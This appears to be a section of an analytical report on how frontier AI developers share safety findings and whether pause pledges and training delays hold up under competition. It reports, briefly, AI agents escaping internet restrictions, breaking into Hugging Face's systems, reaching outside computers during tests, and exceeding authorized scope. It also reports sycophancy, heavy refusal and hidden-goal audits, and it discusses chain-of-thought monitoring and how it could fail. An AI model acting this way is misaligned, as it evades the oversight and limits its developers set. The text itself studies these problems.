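Companies share more sensitive findings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all six had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. Antitrust law is less of an obstacle to sharing this information than to agreeing on a limit to how fast companies develop AI.

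The agreement is hard to evaluate because the companies keep most of what they exchange confidential. It can prevent repeated mistakes only among its members, which did not include xAI or any Chinese developer when the Forum announced the agreement. A contractor such as Irregular may also learn of a fault before any member does.

#### Tests of each other's models

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's public models and published the results on the same day. In *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved about as well as Anthropic's models or better. The researchers were more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help with misuse. Every model tested except o3 had some tendency toward sycophancy, or excessive agreement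 with the user.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in return. The Claude models were good at prioritizing a developer's instructions over a user's, but somewhat worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to get around their safeguards. In a test of factual accuracy, they declined to answer up to 70% of the questions, which reduced false statements but made the models less useful.

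Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) notes that neither company found a seriously misaligned model. VentureBeat reports that both companies found reasoning models more resistant to misuse than general chat models. This agreement is more convincing than one company's result because each used its own tests. The sycophancy result also shows competitors can share a weakness.

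The exercise covered only models the companies had already released, with some outside safeguards turned off. It could not stop a dangerous release, and neither company examined the other's most advanced internal systems. Outside evaluators such as METR, which has worked inside both companies, can go further and carry lessons from one company to another without revealing trade secrets. But if several developers rely on the same evaluator, anything it overlooks may go unnoticed at all of them, as happened with Irregular.

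#### A joint warning about written reasoning

In July 2025 Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and more than 30 colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can sometimes read a plan to misbehave before the model carries it out. The researchers warn that further training could make this reasoning less readable or less faithful to what the model is doing. They recommend that developers measure how well they can monitor the reasoning and consider the result when deciding how to train and release models.

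By publishing together, the researchers warned every developer about the danger before each had to discover it separately. They also identified a failure the laboratories could share. If all of them rely on written reasoning to catch dangerous agents, a change in training methods that made that reasoning unreadable could weaken their monitoring at about the same time. The paper therefore recommends using this monitoring alongside other safety methods.

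### Duplication, replication and withheld results

When a laboratory runs an experiment similar to another's, the work is useful replication if it checks a result that might be wrong or might not hold for a different model, and wasteful duplication if the laboratory would have trusted the earlier result and learns nothing new. If the first laboratory withholds its result, the second duplicates the work by accident, spending effort to learn what the first already knows.

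Suppose there are ten possible safety methods, only one of which works, and testing a method takes a laboratory a year. Five laboratories each work through the list in a random order.

| | Laboratories keep results private | Laboratories divide the list and share results |
|---|---|---|
| Average time until one finds the method | 2.2 years | 1.5 years |
| Average time until all five have it | 8.8 years | 1.5 years |

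Secrecy delays the first discovery by about eight months but delays general use by more than seven years. If any careless laboratory could cause a disaster, the delay in general use matters much more. Sharing only successes would solve most of this problem. Sharing failures as well would keep laboratories from spending years on methods that another had already ruled out. Companies have little reason to publish failures, since doing so attracts few recruits and may help a rival.

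The example assumes that every test gives the right answer. If one laboratory has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting the method that works, and the others trust its result, there is a 20% chance that all five abandon it. If all five tested the method independently, the chance that they all rejected it would be only 0.03% (0.2^5), though it could be much higher if their errors were correlated. Sharing results is therefore most useful when laboratories still repeat the important tests, ideally with different methods.

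### How to measure duplication and correlation

Publications are a poor measure of duplication because they leave out abandoned and secret projects. A better record would list every substantial safety project at each company, including its question, method, cost, dates and result, and whether the team knew of similar work elsewhere. A trusted outside body could compare the lists without showing them to competitors. It could report how much the companies spent on questions that another company had already answered, and how often repeating a test changed the conclusion.

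Researchers comparing models' errors need to remove patterns that only look like shared mistakes. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) shows that some of the apparent structure in models' errors comes from reusing the same prompt or random seed, or from a model's preference for certain answer letters. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses the behavior of other models to estimate how tempting each wrong answer is, then measures how much more often than expected a given pair agrees on it. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) adds a manual search for the underlying faults, because failures that look different can have the same cause.

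To test the laboratories themselves, researchers could build models with hidden faults, such as a secret goal, and give the same models to safety teams at several companies. Each team would investigate without talking to the others. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025 with four teams and one model. Three found the hidden objective, and the fourth, which had much less access to the model, did not. One model is far too few to show whether teams tend to miss the same faults, but researchers could repeat the test with more models.

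Suppose that two companies' teams each miss 30 of 100 planted faults. If their errors were independent, they would have about nine misses in common. If they had 20 in common, the correlation between their failures would be about 0.52 ((0.20 - 0.09)/(0.30 - 0.09)). This correlation is the c in the earlier arithmetic of several attempts, so it would show directly how much protection a second laboratory adds. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, so the test should also include faults that laboratories have discovered in real models but not yet made public.

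Researchers could treat real incidents similarly if every report named the contractors, software and test environments involved. Anyone counting the 2026 incidents could then have seen by early August how many came from one supplier, without waiting for each customer to announce its own incident.

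## Whether one developer's caution survives its rivals

In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down while its two rivals keep racing achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would. That estimate assumes the laboratory keeps to its slower pace. Developers have held back models or interrupted training several times since 2019, and some have promised in writing to stop if a model became too dangerous. Their behavior when rivals were close is the best available evidence on whether caution lasts.

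The cases differ in what the company gave up. A company that delays training postpones a new model's abilities for everyone, including itself. If it trains the model but withholds it from customers, outsiders can't misuse it, though the company's own staff can still use it to help build the next one. A company gives up little when it promises in writing to stop, but keeping that promise could later mean giving up far more than either kind of delay would.

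### Before ChatGPT

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several paragraphs of plausible text. OpenAI published only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model for fake news, spam and impersonation. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November. Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2, as Tech Trenches notes.

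In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five other groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had also adopted staged releases, so OpenAI's example had some influence. But within days, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own full-sized version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. OpenAI still waited more than two months before publishing its full-sized version, and reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI lost little by waiting because it had no product to sell. Outsiders could easily check the delay because they could see which versions were public.

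Google announced a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 and let a limited number of people try it from August 2022, but did not offer it as a product. In December 2022, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, CNBC reported that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff that the company had to be more conservative than a small startup because its reputation was at greater risk. In January 2023, the New York Times described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public that March, less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

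Anthropic trained its first Claude model in the spring of 2022. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company says it chose to use Claude for safety research instead of releasing it, and began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It launched Claude in March 2023, only for users it had approved. The public got access with Claude 2 that July, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. Meanwhile, OpenAI had built a very large lead in customers.

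Google and Anthropic both stopped withholding their chatbots soon after ChatGPT succeeded, which suggests that competition overrode their caution. But a careful company could reasonably have become less worried after seeing millions of people use a similar product without a disaster. Withholding a chatbot also did less good once the public could use a rival's.

### Promises that depend on rivals

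By 2025 the leading developers had published safety policies, and several had reserved the right to relax them if competitors were less careful. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed and that an adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, to announce any adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

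In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of the framework's measures "may depend on whether" other organizations adopted similar ones, because society would be protected only if all of them did. Meta's framework from the same month has a less obvious exception. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the risk, but that promise would no longer apply once a rival had released an equally capable model.

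These clauses make some sense for misuse. If anyone can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company prevents little harm by withholding the same help. They make much less sense for loss of control, because a second system that escapes its developer is a new danger even if another has already escaped. The clauses also let one company's carelessness spread. If four developers each promise to keep a safeguard unless a competitor drops it, any one of them can release the other three from their promises by dropping it.

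#### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made its strongest promise in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, when it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them outran its safety procedures. It imagined loosening these restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

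Anthropic widened this exception in October 2024. It "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if any frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. It reasoned that its own models would then add little to the risk. If it did lower them, it would have to admit how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to act.

Anthropic removed its pledge to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such leads have been rare since 2024.

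Anthropic argued that if a careful company paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to build some of the higher safeguards in its old policy alone, such as protecting model weights from the most capable states, which would probably need government help. Anthropic replaced the pledge with regular public reports on risk and a published plan for improving its safeguards, and it now lists separately what it thinks the whole industry should do.

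This is direct evidence that competition can weaken a promise, because Anthropic gave competition as a reason. It doesn't show that Anthropic's day-to-day safety work got worse. Leaving in place a pledge the company no longer meant to keep would have misled the public, so removing it openly had some merit. But the old pledge mattered most when a rival was close behind and stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic removed it for those circumstances.

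Companies also change promises for reasons that have little to do with rivals, and because they can rewrite their own policies, they may not need a clause about competitors to do so. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had dropped a 2023 commitment to define the fourth level of protection in its policy, including warning signs that a model was approaching it, before reaching the third. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections, it had set capability thresholds for the fourth level but had not published the warning signs. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had changed how the levels worked. Obsolete found the change in a marked-up document linked from Anthropic's website, but not in the main list of revisions.

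### Withholding finished models

#### Mythos

In 2026 Anthropic kept its strongest model, Mythos, from the general public because the model was so good at finding security flaws. Tech Trenches quotes a post by Amodei saying that the company held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic announced the model in April and let selected organizations use it to repair their own systems. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* reported in June that Mythos was still not widely available. On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care (eido-askayo, *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*).

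Outsiders could verify part of this. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, tried the model on more than 50 of its code repositories and concluded that it was a different class of tool from an ordinary coding assistant. So Anthropic had an unusually capable model that most customers could not buy. But only the company knows whether the model was ready for sale in February. Anthropic might also have limited access partly because running a large model takes many scarce chips.

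Anthropic's lead seems to have shrunk. On Epoch AI's index, Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June, only matched GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released in April. The comparison is rough because Fable 5 is not the model Anthropic had been withholding. It also can't show whether Anthropic began selling again because its safeguards were ready or because a competitor had caught up.

Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it, while the restrictions were still in place.

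#### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but reserved its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. At the same time, Anthropic was promoting models that interfered less. It said medical and biological questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.

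This looks like one company taking customers from another that had become more careful, but fewer interventions may mean only that Anthropic's filters had become more accurate. Suppose an old filter blocks 100 requests, five of them dangerous. A new filter that blocks the same five and only ten harmless ones has 85% fewer interventions and prevents just as much misuse. Published figures for how many dangerous requests each filter misses would help distinguish these explanations.

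OpenAI planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), it dropped the plan because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope. This was a more serious step than adding filters, since a shelved model earns nothing. After Anthropic published its prospectus in late October, Mowshowitz was looking ahead to GPT-6.2 Astra in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so OpenAI's customers may only have to wait for a successor. The public could see that GPT-6.1 was not released in October, but not how badly it had done in the tests.

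### Interrupting and postponing training

OpenAI also interrupted training twice in 2026. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August, and began releasing Astra six days later.

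The second interruption was broader and covered some use of existing systems as well as the training of new ones. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. Within days, OpenAI said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident it had added enough safeguards.

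OpenAI was therefore willing to stop while Anthropic was roughly level with it. But both interruptions followed incidents that had already embarrassed the company, and continuing might have led to a worse one. The interruptions are weaker evidence of how OpenAI would respond to a danger that was only predicted.

Anthropic reacted similarly to its own incidents. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the company suspended some pre-release cybersecurity evaluations and its riskier reinforcement learning environments after finding that its models had reached other organizations' computers during tests.

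#### Anthropic's next model

Anthropic's delay of its next pretraining run, from November to January, is a better test because the company says no incident prompted it. StanislavKrym quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. The company is using the time to improve its training data and reinforcement learning environments. Mathur reports that it also now assesses whether each major algorithmic advance is safe and easy to monitor before using it in training. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei said he would extend the delay if Anthropic's progress by January was unsatisfactory.

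Anthropic had only postponed the start of one large training run, though news reports sometimes described this as a halt to AI training. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei acknowledges that they will make up for some of the lost time (UA.News). Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (Tech Trenches). By the end of the month, it had also paused new frontier releases until it could better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

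Anthropic's own policy did not require the delay. Under the February version, Anthropic could have started on time because it had no significant lead over OpenAI. The delay is therefore better evidence of real caution, but Anthropic could also change its mind without breaking a promise.

#### What Google did meanwhile

Hassabis endorsed Amodei's call for pacing in September, but Google did not visibly slow down. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, a site that reposts other outlets' articles. Google says the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an index of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick, who works on Google's AI products, also said in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement.

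These releases show that one careful company doesn't automatically restrain another, but they are weak evidence that Google took advantage of the delays. A company usually needs months to train and test a model, so Google had probably chosen much of this schedule before OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. Google was also somewhat careful. It announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September with restricted access, and Mowshowitz described it as still in its evaluation period about a month later. An outsider would need Google's earlier plans to show that it had sped up. Google has also said nothing publicly about when its next pretraining run starts, so it may have delayed that too.

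### What a delay costs

Anthropic's share prospectus gives the most detailed account of what a developer risks by waiting. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus, so it has a reason to word it carefully. But it also has a reason to list even unlikely problems, because a warning protects it if they occur. The warnings are therefore better evidence of how a delay could hurt the company than of how much it would.

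Anthropic's business depends heavily on new models. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in over 80% of the previous quarter's revenue. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that Anthropic's draft prospectus said the company needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases to compete. Anthropic also told investors that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its rivals, according to NDTV. One frontier training run can take months and cost many millions of dollars, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

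Anthropic hasn't said what it expects the present delay to cost, but its growth suggests an upper limit. According to Mowshowitz, its revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter, 45% more than in the second. If growth continued at that rate and the delay pushed all of it back by six weeks, later revenue would be about 16% lower than without the delay (1 - 1.45^(-6/13)), or about $2.7 billion lower in a quarter the size of the third. The true cost is probably much smaller, because Anthropic can keep improving and selling its existing models during the delay, and the postponed model would not have earned anything for months.

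Some of Anthropic's costs continue whether or not it trains new models. Yeni Şafak puts the company's commitments to rent chips and servers at $417 billion or more. During a delay, Anthropic can use this computing power for customers or safety research. But safety research normally gets a small share. The company said that safety took 6% of its computing power for AI research in a sample week in July, The Indian Express reports.

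Anthropic can nevertheless wait longer than most companies could. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Its founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so outside investors can't easily overrule them. A startup that had to raise money every year would be in a much weaker position. But Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement. A six-week delay would fit that plan, but giving up self-improvement for several years would not.

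Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day Amodei published his essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, but the rise is weak evidence of how much waiting hurts a developer. Five weeks earlier, the prospectus had disclosed a delay of more than a month, so investors already knew about it. Tech Trenches adds that the company was joining several widely followed share indexes at the close of trading that day, which forced some funds to buy its shares.

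The greater worry is that investors will make caution harder in later years. David Hsu, who studies technology companies at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The company warned that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

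### The cases compared

| What the developer held back | How long | What rivals did | Cost to the developer | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: full GPT-2 (2019) | 9 months | Some copied the staged release, others published replicas | Small | Nearly everything |
| Google: LaMDA as a product | 22 months, to Bard's release | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | A large early lead in customers | That it existed and was not on sale |
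| Anthropic: first Claude | About a year | OpenAI launched ChatGPT | Early customers | The release date, but not when it was ready |
| Anthropic: Mythos (2026) | 4 months | OpenAI released a comparable model | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | Its abilities, but not when it was ready |
| OpenAI: training after Hugging Face | 2 weeks or more | Anthropic released new models with fewer interventions | Undisclosed | The incident, but not the pause itself |
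| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Google released Gemini 4 models | Undisclosed | That it missed its planned month |
| Anthropic: next pretraining run | At least 6 weeks | Google released Gemini 4 models | Not yet known | A legal disclosure, but no original schedule |

### Two explanations

One explanation of this record is that competition gradually makes developers less cautious. Anthropic first allowed exceptions to its pledge only in an extreme emergency, then allowed them if any rival was careless, and then dropped the pledge. Google accepted more risk after ChatGPT, and both OpenAI and Google added provisions about their competitors' behavior to their policies. All of these changes were toward less caution, and in most cases the company named its competitors as a reason.

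The other possibility is that companies can accept real delays when incidents, staff and reputation give them reason to. The interruptions of 2026 happened when the two leaders were almost level, which is when the race models predict the least caution. OpenAI's agents had just embarrassed it by breaking into Hugging Face's systems. Over a thousand employees of frontier companies had asked for help in slowing the industry down, and a company that ignored them might have lost staff its rivals wanted to hire. Both leaders also faced the threat of new laws.

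Both explanations can be correct because they concern different decisions. A company that delays briefly knows roughly what its rivals are doing and can start again at any time. If it makes a binding promise, it has to accept whatever lead its rivals gain. Competition seems to have made companies much less willing to make binding promises, while leaving them some freedom to delay.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post uses probabilities to explain why a company might accept a delay but refuse to stop. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds the decisive system and a 60% chance if a rival does. If Anthropic has a 40% chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 68% (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6). If Anthropic stops for good, a rival builds the system and the chance falls to 60%. If a six-week delay instead lowers Anthropic's chance of being first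 to 35%, the delay is still worthwhile as long as it raises the chance that Anthropic's own system turns out well from 80% to at least about 83%.

The 40% and 35% figures are invented for this example, and the argument depends on Anthropic being right that it is safer than its rivals. Every developer may think the same about itself. If they all do, each will accept a short delay but none will stop, however high the total risk becomes.

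The delays so far have also been short compared with the gaps between companies. The frontier moves by less than two points on Epoch AI's index in six weeks, much less than the uncertainty in any model's score. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had slowed down too. The same commenter thinks that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn delayed it by about as much time as Anthropic was giving up, so waiting may have barely changed Anthropic's position relative to OpenAI.

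The four-month delay for Mythos is the strongest case of a company giving up a lead, if Amodei's account is accurate. No company has yet delayed for a year while a rival continued at full speed, so there is little evidence about whether one would wait as long as appears necessary under Gan's model.

### Checking a delay against a private schedule

Outsiders can't measure a delay if they don't know the planned date. If a company says it moved a training run from November to January, the public may eventually learn that the run began in January, but it can't tell whether the company had been ready in November. A shortage of chips, an unfinished dataset or a disappointing experiment could have postponed the run anyway.

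Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that an apparent pause might just be a gap in Anthropic's normal training cycle. The company may have just finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next weeks on the later stages of training, which use many of the same chips. A third commenter replies that an employee would probably expose such an obvious deception. That offers some protection, but an employee might not know the original schedule or might disagree with colleagues about what had caused the gap.

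Anthropic probably didn't invent the delay, because it disclosed it to investors in its prospectus on 26 October, before the date it says the run would have started. For this reason, Tech Trenches accepts that the company moved something. But the prospectus doesn't settle how much of the delay was for safety. According to EconoTimes's summary of it, Anthropic's reason was to protect its model weights from theft, while Amodei's essay added better alignment. Stronger security also protects the company's own property, so Anthropic might have waited even if it had no concern for the public.

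A company could make its next delay much easier to verify by giving an outside evaluator its training plan in advance. This should be the plan the company uses to reserve chips and assign staff, because it could otherwise submit an early date that it never meant to meet. If the company doesn't want to reveal the plan to anyone yet, it can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the document. When it later releases the plan, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

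The evaluator would then need records of how the company used its chips, to confirm that the company hadn't started the run under another name. It would also need a history of earlier runs. If the company's past five runs started an average of four weeks late for ordinary reasons, a six-week delay would reflect only about two weeks of additional caution. METR's staff at Anthropic are in a good position to collect these records, although Anthropic may redact details that would reveal its technology.

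Even perfect records of this delay would not show whether a company stays cautious under competitive pressure. To judge that, evaluators would need to know in advance what standard the model must meet, and then see what the company did when a rival moved clearly ahead. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed it could build AI safely, but Mowshowitz sees no explanation of how it would reach that conclusion. A published standard would make the promise more specific.

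Anthropic faces a small version of this test in January. If Google or OpenAI has a much stronger model by then, and Anthropic's security or alignment work still falls short of its standard, starting on time would support the view that competition weakens caution. Delaying again would be better evidence of lasting caution than the first six-week delay, since the company would be visibly falling behind by waiting. If it meets the standard and starts in January, outsiders will learn little about how it behaves under pressure, unless it publishes the standard and lets METR confirm the result.
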